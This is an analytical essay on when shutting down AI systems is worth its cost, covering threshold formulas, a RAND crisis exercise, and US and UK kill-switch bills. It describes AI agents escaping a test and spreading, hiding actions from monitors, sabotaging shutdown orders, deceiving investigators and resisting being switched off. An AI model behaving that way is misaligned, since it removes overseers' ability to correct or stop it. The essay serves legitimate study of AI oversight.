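A week without AI services would cost an estimated $5.8 billion worldwide, less than the $23 billion cost of a three-day power cut in one American region. But the high estimate for AI is $25.5 billion, slightly more than the power cut, so we can't tell from financial cost alone which is worse.

For now, the risk of death makes a power cut of that size worse than the withdrawal of an AI model. Judging by the 2003 blackout in New York, such a cut could kill hundreds of people, while no reported withdrawal of an AI model has killed anyone. The Texas survey's results barely reflect this danger. Households in which somebody's health depends on electricity would pay more than others to avoid a short power cut but no more than others to avoid a long one, even though long cuts are more likely to outlast the battery in a breathing machine.

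Economists can add deaths to the total by giving each one a price, but the result depends on the price. For a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, Stix and colleagues use $50,000 per life, a figure from the American judge Richard Posner. At that price, 300 deaths would add $15 million to the cost of a $23 billion power cut, less than a tenth of one per cent. American regulators commonly use more than $10 million per life, which would add at least $3 billion. Counting deaths can also change which models a provider should withdraw first. A program that writes advertisements may earn far more than one that helps nurses notice when a patient is deteriorating, so a provider that considered only revenue would withdraw the nurses' program first.

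The money figures also depend on who bears the loss. Brattle points out that poorer households may be willing to pay less for a reliable supply because they have less to spend. Suppose two districts use the same amount of electricity, but households in the richer one would pay $12 to avoid a cut and those in the poorer one would pay $4. An official who minimises the total dollar loss will cut off the poorer district, even if its residents suffer just as much and have fewer generators. Counting each household equally would remove the reason for choosing that district. It would not change how a power cut ranks against an AI shutdown, because a long power cut also harms poor people more.

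Including a breakdown of public order would not change that ranking either. Nobody knows how to estimate its cost, and researchers disagree about how likely it is. But long, widespread failures of power or communications are what could cause it, and those are already the most expensive options, so including it would only widen the gap between them and the others.

The length of the shutdown can change the ranking, because each day probably does more harm than the one before once people's reserves have run out. But the formula for lost load, like the calculators for internet shutdowns, assigns the same cost to the tenth day as to the first unless somebody changes V. Households in the Texas survey would pay only 41 per cent more to avoid three days without power than to avoid one, which suggests an even lower cost for later days. Brattle warns against using its figures for such long cuts in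 disaster planning, partly because few people have experienced one.

If the loss grows with the number of days raised to the power of 1.5, a ten-day cut would cost about 32 times as much as a one-day cut. A government choosing between cutting off one region for ten days and ten similar regions for a day each should then prefer the ten short cuts. The simple formula, however, gives both plans the same cost, and the household survey implies that the single long cut would cost less. Short cuts also wouldn't shut down a data centre that has two days' diesel for its generators.

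## Weighing the cost of a shutdown against the danger

Judged by expected costs alone, officials should shut down a dangerous AI system if that averts more damage than it causes. Splitting the averted damage into three parts gives a rule they can calculate with:

p × e × L > S

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the harm the system would do if it kept running, e is the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and S is the cost of the shutdown, which economists can estimate roughly from measures such as the value of lost load. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability above which the shutdown is worth its cost:

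p = S / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system might do $5 trillion of harm and a shutdown would prevent half of it. A $50 billion shutdown is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2 per cent likely, but a $2 trillion shutdown is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 80 per cent likely. If the shutdown would cost more than $2.5 trillion, officials should not order it even when they are certain of the danger. They need a cheaper way to stop the system, or one that prevents more of the harm.

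With the same L and e, the cost estimates for different kinds of shutdown give very different thresholds:

| What stops | Estimated cost | Worthwhile if the danger is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| All AI services worldwide for a week | $5.8 billion | 0.2% |
| A twentieth of America's electricity for three days | $23 billion | 0.9% |
| All of America's electricity for a day | $150 billion | 6% |
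| AI that does most of the world's production | $16.7 trillion | Never |

This table overstates the case for the power cuts, because backup generators could keep data centres running through much or all of each cut. If the one-day national cut prevented only 2 per cent of the harm, its threshold would be 150 per cent, so it would never be worthwhile.

The cost of a shutdown is also smaller than the benefit people get from the AI, because the AI's accidents stop too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) argues that the value of AI is its benefits minus the costs of its accidents, misuse and disruption. He expects accidents to become routine, as the sociologist Charles Perrow predicted for any complex technology whose parts are tightly linked. If AI brings a country $10 billion a week and its accidents cost $4 billion, a week's shutdown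 costs $6 billion, plus the cost of stopping and restarting. In two of the four hypothetical futures Jackson describes, accidents cost more than AI brings in, which shows why S should not equal the full benefit of AI.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate alarm can be false most of the times it goes off, if real danger is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 suspicious incidents are dangerous. An alarm detects 99 of them, but it also goes off for 5 per cent of the harmless incidents, or 4,995 times. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are real. This is just below the 2 per cent threshold, so officials should not order the $50 billion shutdown based on the alarm alone. If engineers cut false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless incidents, 9 per cent of alarms would be real and the shutdown would be worthwhile.

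The rule already allows for false alarms, because they lower p. If the danger is real in exactly one case out of 50, then 49 out of 50 shutdowns are unnecessary, and the necessary one prevents just enough harm to cover the cost of all 50. The public may well lose patience before the necessary shutdown comes. Companies might keep hidden copies of their models, and operators might ignore the order. If these reactions reduced e from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for the $50 billion shutdown would rise from 2 to 10 per cent.

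A false alarm costs less if the first step is small. Pausing one model for an hour might cost $10 million and prevent only a tenth of the harm, but it would still be worthwhile if the probability of harm were above 0.002 per cent. Engineers could use the hour to find out whether the alarm was real.

Companies have had little guidance on where to set such thresholds. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, described work on the question as "nascent". It gives two examples of models withdrawn for much less than a catastrophe: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica because it made things up. Both had been public for only days and nobody depended on them, so S was close to zero and even a small harm justified withdrawing them.

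### Waiting for evidence

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will do $5 trillion of harm. A shutdown today would cost $200 billion and prevent half the harm, so its expected benefit is $250 billion and its expected net gain is $50 billion. The rule therefore favours a shutdown, although officials may be able to learn more by waiting.

But suppose investigators will know for certain within a week whether the danger is real. If a shutdown would cost the same and work as well after that week, officials should wait, because there is a 90 per cent chance they will not need one. The expected gain from waiting is 10 per cent of $2.3 trillion, or $230 billion.

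During that week, however, the AI system might copy itself to more machines, and more people might come to rely on it. If a shutdown next week would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm and cost $600 billion, the expected gain from waiting falls to $40 billion, and officials should act today. In general, waiting for conclusive evidence is better if

p × (e₂ × L − S₂) > p × e × L − S

where e₂ and S₂ are the values of e and S after the wait. In this example, if the cost stayed at $200 billion, waiting would be better as long as the later shutdown could still prevent more than 14 per cent of the harm. Waiting is therefore often sensible when a system is confined to a few known machines, and dangerous when it is spreading.

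The calculation also assumes that evidence will emerge during the week, but a system capable of deceiving investigators might look harmless throughout. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider the extreme case, in which an AI system that has taken over society's main decisions will not let people switch it off. By then e is zero, so more evidence would not help.

### When the loss is human extinction

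If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero justifies any shutdown. Officials would have to cut off a country's electricity because of a story that was almost certainly false. But the shutdown might also carry a tiny risk of extinction, for example if another nuclear power mistook an electromagnetic pulse used in the shutdown for an attack. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, so the rule could not be used to choose between them.

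One way to decide is to compare the extinction risk from a shutdown with the risk from leaving the AI running, and choose whichever is lower. This works for a shutdown by nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which might cause a war. It is less helpful for withdrawing a chatbot, because under this rule even the slightest reduction in extinction risk would outweigh any amount of ordinary hardship.

Another solution is to put a finite value on each life, though the result then depends heavily on that value. At Posner's $50,000 per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $400 trillion. A shutdown that cost $50 billion and halved the risk would then be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above one in 4,000. At the $10 million per life that American regulators commonly use, the threshold is one in 800,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe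 is one in 800,000 or one in eight million.

Experts also disagree widely about p. Growiec and Prettner reproduce estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 per cent, a group of "superforecasters" at 0.38 per cent, another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, at 20 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95 per cent. If a worldwide halt to AI development cost $2 trillion and halved the risk, and each life were valued at $50,000, the halt would be worthwhile if p were above 1 per cent. It would therefore be worthwhile on Bengio's estimate but not on the superforecasters'. Valuing each life at $10 million lowers the threshold to 0.005 per cent, which would make the halt worthwhile on the superforecasters' estimate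 too.

These estimates concern AI in general over many years. The chance that one misbehaving model will destroy humanity this week is far smaller, so someone who accepts Bengio's 20 per cent has no reason to use it as p when deciding whether to shut that model down.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The rule treats all deaths alike, whether a government causes them by cutting the power or an AI system causes them because the government did nothing. But many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. For example, they would not let a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

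Officials could allow for this by giving extra weight to harm that they themselves cause. If they count that harm three times, the threshold for the $50 billion shutdown rises from 2 to 6 per cent, and the $2 trillion shutdown is never worthwhile. But the moral argument gives no reason to choose a weight of three rather than two or ten.

In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground. The court held that the state could not sacrifice innocent passengers, even if they were likely to die anyway. Someone who accepts that reasoning might also refuse to stop an AI system with a power cut that would turn off a patient's ventilator. The cases differ, though, because the passengers were certain to die if the air force fired, whereas a government planning a power cut can move patients to places with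 generators. If it could have moved them and did not, the moral objection to the power cut is much stronger.

People pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection, so they can blame their government for deaths it could have prevented. The difference between causing deaths and allowing them therefore matters less for a government than for a private person, though it may still matter.

The objection applies more to power cuts than to withdrawing an AI model. A company that withdraws its own model stops providing help, while a government that cuts off a household takes away electricity that someone else supplies. The difference is less clear if the company encouraged hospitals to rely on its model and then withdrew it without warning.

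### The case for a halt and the case against

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, wants governments to prepare for a much larger shutdown. Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an off switch from a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They define an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let governments stop dangerous AI development and use whenever they chose. A halt would be a worldwide stop to developing and deploying frontier models until researchers had good reason to think it safe to continue, which might take decades.

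They compare the off switch and halt with three alternatives: a race led by the US government, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate only the off switch and halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They also list its drawbacks, including that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. These ratings are their own judgement and depend on the belief that extinction is likely if AI development continues on its present course.

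The case for an off switch is easier to accept than the case for a halt, because building a switch does not commit anyone to using it. Suppose the switch costs $20 billion to build, and there is a 5 per cent chance that officials will one day be certain of a danger that would do $5 trillion of damage, half of which they could prevent by using the switch. If using it would cost $50 billion, having the switch is worth about $122 billion. If using it would cost $2 trillion, having the switch is still worth $25 billion, slightly more than it cost to build. If using it would cost more than $2.1 trillion, the switch isn't worth building unless the hardship a shutdown would cause can be reduced. A full calculation would also subtract the risk of hackers or an abusive government using the switch.

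Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about regulation from international law. They argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle together oblige governments to regulate AI now. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. But the same principle can be used against a shutdown, which might also do serious and irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this objection to strong versions of the principle. Precaution is a good reason to prepare, but officials still need to compare the two risks before they act.

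Opponents of a halt emphasise the medicine and economic growth that people would miss. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, argued in 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. His argument holds only if AI would save more lives than it endangered. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a generous assumption because new medicines take years to test and distribute. A ten-year halt would then result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

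Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of immediate extinction a government that cared only about people's welfare should accept in return for faster growth. They compare the welfare people would have without advanced AI, W₀, with what they would have if it worked as hoped, W₁. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − W₀ / W₁

If W₀ is 100 and W₁ is 125, for example, the government should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. The result depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, θ. When θ is 1.5 and consumption is measured in multiples of bare subsistence, a person's welfare is 1.8 at a hundred times subsistence and 1.98 at ten thousand times, and it can never exceed 2. When θ is 1, the same increase in consumption doubles welfare, and there is no upper limit.

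The table shows the highest acceptable risk if growth without advanced AI is 1.75 per cent a year and people discount future welfare by 3 per cent a year:

| θ | AI raises growth to 5% | AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 9% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The text of the paper misprints the 0.28 per cent as 0.0028 per cent. Growiec and Prettner consider values of θ above 1 more realistic, because most studies of how people respond to risk find such values. At those values, people should give up enormous growth to avoid even a small chance of extinction. However, their model does not count longer lives as a separate benefit. The economist Charles Jones has found that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would also reduce death rates, because lives are then at stake on both sides of the choice. Medical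 benefits are therefore a stronger argument for continuing than higher incomes.

The answer also depends on how much weight future generations get. With θ at 1.5, growth at 30 per cent and a 3 per cent discount rate, the government in the model would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years later. With a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, it would require a delay of more than 3,500 years. Someone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people today will reject the 3 per cent rate and the result it produces.

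### Reducing the cost before it is needed

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could become as central to daily life as the internet, so that shutting it down would be "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". Growiec and Prettner describe an extreme scenario in which AI runs the whole economy, with factories and computers that people cannot understand, operate or maintain, and then stops working. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violence, and might not survive.

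In this scenario the AI fails by itself, perhaps after a faulty change to its own software, but the hardship would be similar if a government shut it down. Growiec and Prettner point out that a stoppage immediately after the AI took over would do no harm, because people would still have their own ways of producing things. In the threshold rule, this means S starts near zero and may eventually approach L, at which point a shutdown is no longer worthwhile at any probability.

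This danger is a weak argument against an off switch, because without one people would still lose the AI if it failed and could not stop it if it became dangerous. High shutdown costs are a better argument for limiting dependence early, while change is still easy, although Collingridge's dilemma means that nobody may yet know which kinds of dependence will matter.

Limiting dependence on AI also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI program warns nurses about patients who are getting worse, and saves 50 lives a year in a group of hospitals. If the hospitals refuse to use it to avoid depending on it, 50 more patients die each year, whether or not anyone ever orders a shutdown. If they use it but practise working without it one day a month, they keep most of the benefit. One or two more patients would still die each year because of the practice days, unless the hospitals brought in extra nurses.

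A fallback is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If extra staff and training cost $1 million a year and would cut the loss from a week without AI from $100 million to $10 million, they pay for themselves when the chance of such a week is above 1.1 per cent a year. Fallbacks would also help during accidental outages, so an organisation may want them even if it thinks a deliberate shutdown is very unlikely. Jackson recommends keeping older or manual methods in infrastructure, though he accepts they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also wants data centres to be able to shut down selectively, which would reduce S without limiting anyone's use of AI.

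If no human method can replace the AI, as with the computers that keep an unstable fighter aircraft in the air, the only way to avoid depending on it is not to use it. Giving up a treatment that only AI can provide would lead to deaths, so the case for doing so has to be correspondingly strong. The case for giving up a program is much weaker if employees could do its work after a few days' practice.

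Jackson also addresses the fear that caution will leave a company or country behind. In a hypothetical case, the first country to develop advanced AI gains $100 billion a year from it and loses $98 billion a year to accidents. A rival starts ten years later, gains the same amount, and loses 5 per cent less to accidents. The leader is $20 billion ahead when the rival starts, but the rival nets $6.9 billion a year to the leader's $2 billion and overtakes it in just over four years. The rival catches up this quickly only because accidents consume nearly all of the leader's gains. If the leader's accidents cost only $10 billion a year, the rival would need about 1,800 years to catch up.

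### The advantage of being indispensable

Under the threshold rule, a company can protect its AI from shutdown at its customers' expense, without making the AI less dangerous. Suppose that withdrawing its model would cost customers $50 billion, and that officials should therefore withdraw it if a $5 trillion danger is more than 2 per cent likely. If the customers then dismiss the staff who could do the work by hand, and the cost rises to $500 billion, officials should wait until the danger is 20 per cent likely.

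Nobody has shown that AI companies make customers dependent in order to make a shutdown harder, and competition for customers would encourage dependence anyway. Users may also resist a shutdown, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares them to people with a stake in Bitcoin. Growiec and Prettner write that the decision to take the gamble may rest with a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

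Customers have some reason to avoid depending on one supplier, because a supplier they cannot replace can raise its prices. But each customer has too little reason to prepare for the harm its dependence does to others. Jackson describes a similar problem from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when businesses hesitated to pay for protection that would do them little good if the firms they were connected to stayed vulnerable. Rules that apply to every firm can help.

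Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required banks considered "too big to fail" to hold extra capital and plan how they could close without causing others to fail. They could likewise require an AI company to show how its customers would manage if it withdrew its most widely used model. Officials should have someone outside the company test its answer, because a company that wants to keep its model running has an incentive to exaggerate the hardship of losing it.

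### Choosing in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what people said they would do in a simulated crisis. RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with participants playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the last run. Most of the others were analysts at RAND or other research organisations.

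The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, the participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was an AI agent acting by itself, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

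All four groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected. But they doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, and asked how to stop only the riskiest systems. They knew that emergency measures would have serious side effects on society and asked for estimates, but nobody could provide them. They had to choose without knowing the rule's p or S. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

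The exercise then moved forward a week. Participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had since spread through computer systems around the world, and were taking control of factories. The officials now had the evidence they had lacked, but many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their options ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others objected that people might destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

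Smith and colleagues recorded discussions rather than votes, so their report does not show how many participants would have accepted a given amount of hardship. The exercise was also designed to find out what capabilities people would want in such a crisis, so participants predictably asked for more. Their preference for targeted shutdowns is still informative, because they could have ordered a nationwide shutdown without harming any real people.

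Some groups discussed what the country could have done beforehand and considered building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. They worried about security and civil rights, and about how to get so many manufacturers to cooperate. Some suggested making the switches physical, so that they would still work after an AI agent had taken over a machine's software. In every run, at least some participants wanted to use AI to defend against the attack, which they could not have done if all AI services had been shut down.

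## Shutdown powers and backup duties in law

The players in RAND's exercise could order any shutdown they liked, but real officials need a law that allows it. That law has to specify who may give the order and what must have happened first. It can also require someone to assess the harm that the shutdown itself would do. Most of the shutdown powers that lawmakers have proposed since 2024 cover the first two points in detail and the third briefly or not at all.

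### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to make sure it could promptly shut down the model and every version still under its control, and write down the conditions under which it would do so.

The developer would have decided whether to shut down a model. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves; the attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction. When shutting down a model, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

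This duty required developers to consider the harm, without guidance on how much was too much. Developers might also have struggled to estimate the harm, because they often do not know what their customers use a model for. In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, and it might have been no easier to identify users who were running a waterworks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The same objection applies to the shutdown clause, since the harm from withdrawing a model also depends on where it is used. A year later, California passed a law on frontier models that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require an off switch.

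### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would move the decision from the company to the government. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

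The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude new models. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic withdrew it and had earned nothing in 2025, so it would pass only if revenue from Anthropic's older models counted, which the wording leaves open. A model that a company uses only internally might also be excluded, because outsiders cannot buy access to it. The secretary could close both gaps in the new definitions that the bill requires within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

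Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
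- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is very broad, and would include an AI agent that loosened its own safety restrictions without permission, even if nothing came of it. But the incident must already have happened, so the secretary could not stop a well-behaved model just because it was capable of catastrophic harm. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill's text is.

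Incidents during structured testing do not count either. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill does not settle whether this exclusion would cover that attack. OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of the test, and the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out.

The secretary would also write rules about what companies must be able to do, and would have to consider requiring graduated steps. A company could slow the system down, limit users' access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, as Anthropic did when it moved its own users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. When writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical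 infrastructure.

An emergency order need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. This list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could probably also order a switch to a backup, but would not have to.

Suppose 300 hospitals use an AI model to set medication doses, and the model starts hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it. Patients would hardly notice a shutdown if every hospital had a fallback and had practised using it last month, but some might die if no hospital had one. The incident is the same in both cases, so under the emergency test, a shutdown order that is proportionate in one is proportionate in the other. That test leaves out S, the cost of the shutdown, which the threshold rule would count.

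The bill does not forbid the secretary from asking about the hospitals, and a sensible secretary would. American judges can also overturn an official's decision if the official ignored an important aspect of the problem. However, the bill gives the right of appeal to the AI company, so the hospitals would need another legal route to challenge the order. They might also get no warning, because the company has to notify users only after it receives the order, and only as far as practicable.

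The bill has not become law, and President Trump, who would normally have to sign it, has rejected further safeguards. Until Congress passes something like it, the government has to improvise when it wants a model withdrawn, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

### A British switch for data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported his clause, NC12, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also supported the clause.

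UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life, significant damage to national security, or large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services.

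Large-scale disruption would therefore have counted if an AI system caused it, but not if the minister caused it by closing a data centre that hospitals and banks relied on. NC12 did not expressly require the minister to weigh the disruption from a shutdown, although British courts can review whether a minister has ignored something plainly relevant.

The clause also covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, which are the systems people would miss most. A criminal's private hacking agent seems to fall outside the definition, though nobody else would miss it. So does a model still in training, although ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

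Data centre operators would have had to install equipment to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. These exercises could show that the switch works, but not whether a hospital could manage afterwards, unless the hospital took part.

Attackers could also exploit a remote shutdown switch. In the debate on NC12, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A hostile government that broke into a minister's link to the data centres could do considerably more damage than by stopping buses.

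The American and British proposals differ in what happens once somebody has given an order:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of it | Users, as far as practicable, and Congress | Parliament, within seven days |
| How a company can object | Petition the secretary within 48 hours, or a court within 60 days | Apply to the High Court after enforcement action |
| Compensation | No provision | The High Court may order it |
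| Regular exercises | No provision | Required |
| Conditions for restarting | No provision | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |

An American company would have to obey while its petition was pending, and the petition would fail if the secretary did not decide within five days. The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is about a tenth of OpenAI's daily revenue, if it really takes in nearly $70 billion a year, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to stop its most profitable model.

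In NC12, the right to go to the High Court comes with the enforcement powers, which would let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves when they believed an operator was breaking the regulations. The clause does not set out a separate appeal against the original order. It mentions compensation only in connection with an application by the operator or provider, so a payroll company that rented space in the building might get nothing. The conditions for restarting would also affect other tenants, because if forty companies shared a data centre, thirty-nine of them might have to wait for an investigation into the fortieth.

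The Commons passed the Bill without a shutdown power for AI on 16 June 2026, the day of the debate. When the Lords took it up in July, the Earl of Effingham, speaking for the opposition, said that AI did not appear to feature in it, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again in September. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that his amendment would have let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, and that he called it a "vital safety net". The government refused within days. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies had a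 clear responsibility to develop their products safely.

Ministers mostly argued that a shutdown would not work, and said little about the hardship it would cause. Their argument is strong against any plan to rid Britain of AI, since American companies can serve British customers from abroad. It is weaker against the amendment. If an AI system in a London data centre is attacking British hospitals, stopping it helps those hospitals, even if somebody could later start another copy in another country.

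An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes the argument about hardship in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. This is a good reason not to shut everything down, but NC12 would also have allowed a minister to stop a single AI system.

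A week before the refusal, the government's own amendments included a power that could make customers stop using AI. A proposal in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order an organisation that provides essential services to disable or stop using a supplier's product if it might threaten national security. The proposal does not mention AI but seems broad enough to include it. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and its requirements proportionate to its aim. The minister would also have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, unless national security prevented it, and would always have to allow a reasonable time to comply.

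This comes closer than NC12 to taking the harm into account, because a hospital can explain during the consultation what would happen to its patients. It could also give the hospital time to prepare. But the AI model would keep running for everyone else, including whoever was misusing it.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained that his plans contained no new regulatory power and no timetable (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) thinks the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in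 the world and test their products (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

When the Bill returned to the Commons, it included a clause on incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information about such incidents. The clause would not let a minister shut anything down. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, thinks it is too weak because it does not oblige anyone to report a near miss.

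### Protected in Britain, first to be cut off in Texas

In September 2024, the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. This gave the industry closer support from the security agencies and more help from government during outages and attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also regulate larger data centres as essential services. The minister who introduced it in the Lords pointed out that data centres hold NHS patient records and run financial systems. Operators would have to secure their networks, report serious incidents within 24 hours and warn customers likely to be affected.

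Texas, by contrast, puts homes ahead of large new electricity users such as data centres when power is short. Under Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows them to be disconnected during a shortage if the grid operator would otherwise have to cut off other customers. As a shortage approaches, the operator can also have them reduce their demand or switch to their own generators.

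Texan lawmakers weighed the harm of a disconnection once, in advance, for a whole class of users. Their judgement is reasonable on average, because power cuts can kill people in cold homes, as they did in the winter storm of 2021, and most data centres, unlike most homes, have generators. But it can still be badly wrong for a particular building.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts, 95 to train a new AI model and five to run the patient records of several hospitals. If the utility disconnects the building and its generators fail, the hospitals lose access to their patient records. If the government protects the building as critical, the training continues during a shortage while about 24,000 homes that could have used those 95 megawatts go without power. This estimate assumes that one megawatt supplies about 250 Texas homes at peak demand, when shortages usually occur. Either classification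 is right for only some of the computers, because it applies to the whole building and the harm depends on what each computer is doing.

The operator could avoid both outcomes by stopping the training and keeping the records running. In 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids were under strain, so this is practical, at least for a company that controls its own computers. The operator of a building with many tenants would need to know what each was doing, and might need contracts allowing it to switch off some before others.

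The law can class a data centre as critical and still allow it to be switched off. Nuclear power stations are critical infrastructure, and they must be able to stop a reactor within seconds. A sudden shutdown is tolerable because Britain's grid operator keeps enough reserve to cover the loss of its largest single source of electricity. If hospitals had a similar backup for their data centre, a minister could close it with much less harm.

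Ministers would first have to know who relies on which systems. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in the June debate that she had been asking for seven years how much the government depends on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing. She said nobody in government tracks it. Without such records, even a minister with a legal duty to weigh the disruption would mostly be guessing.

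### Duties to have a fallback

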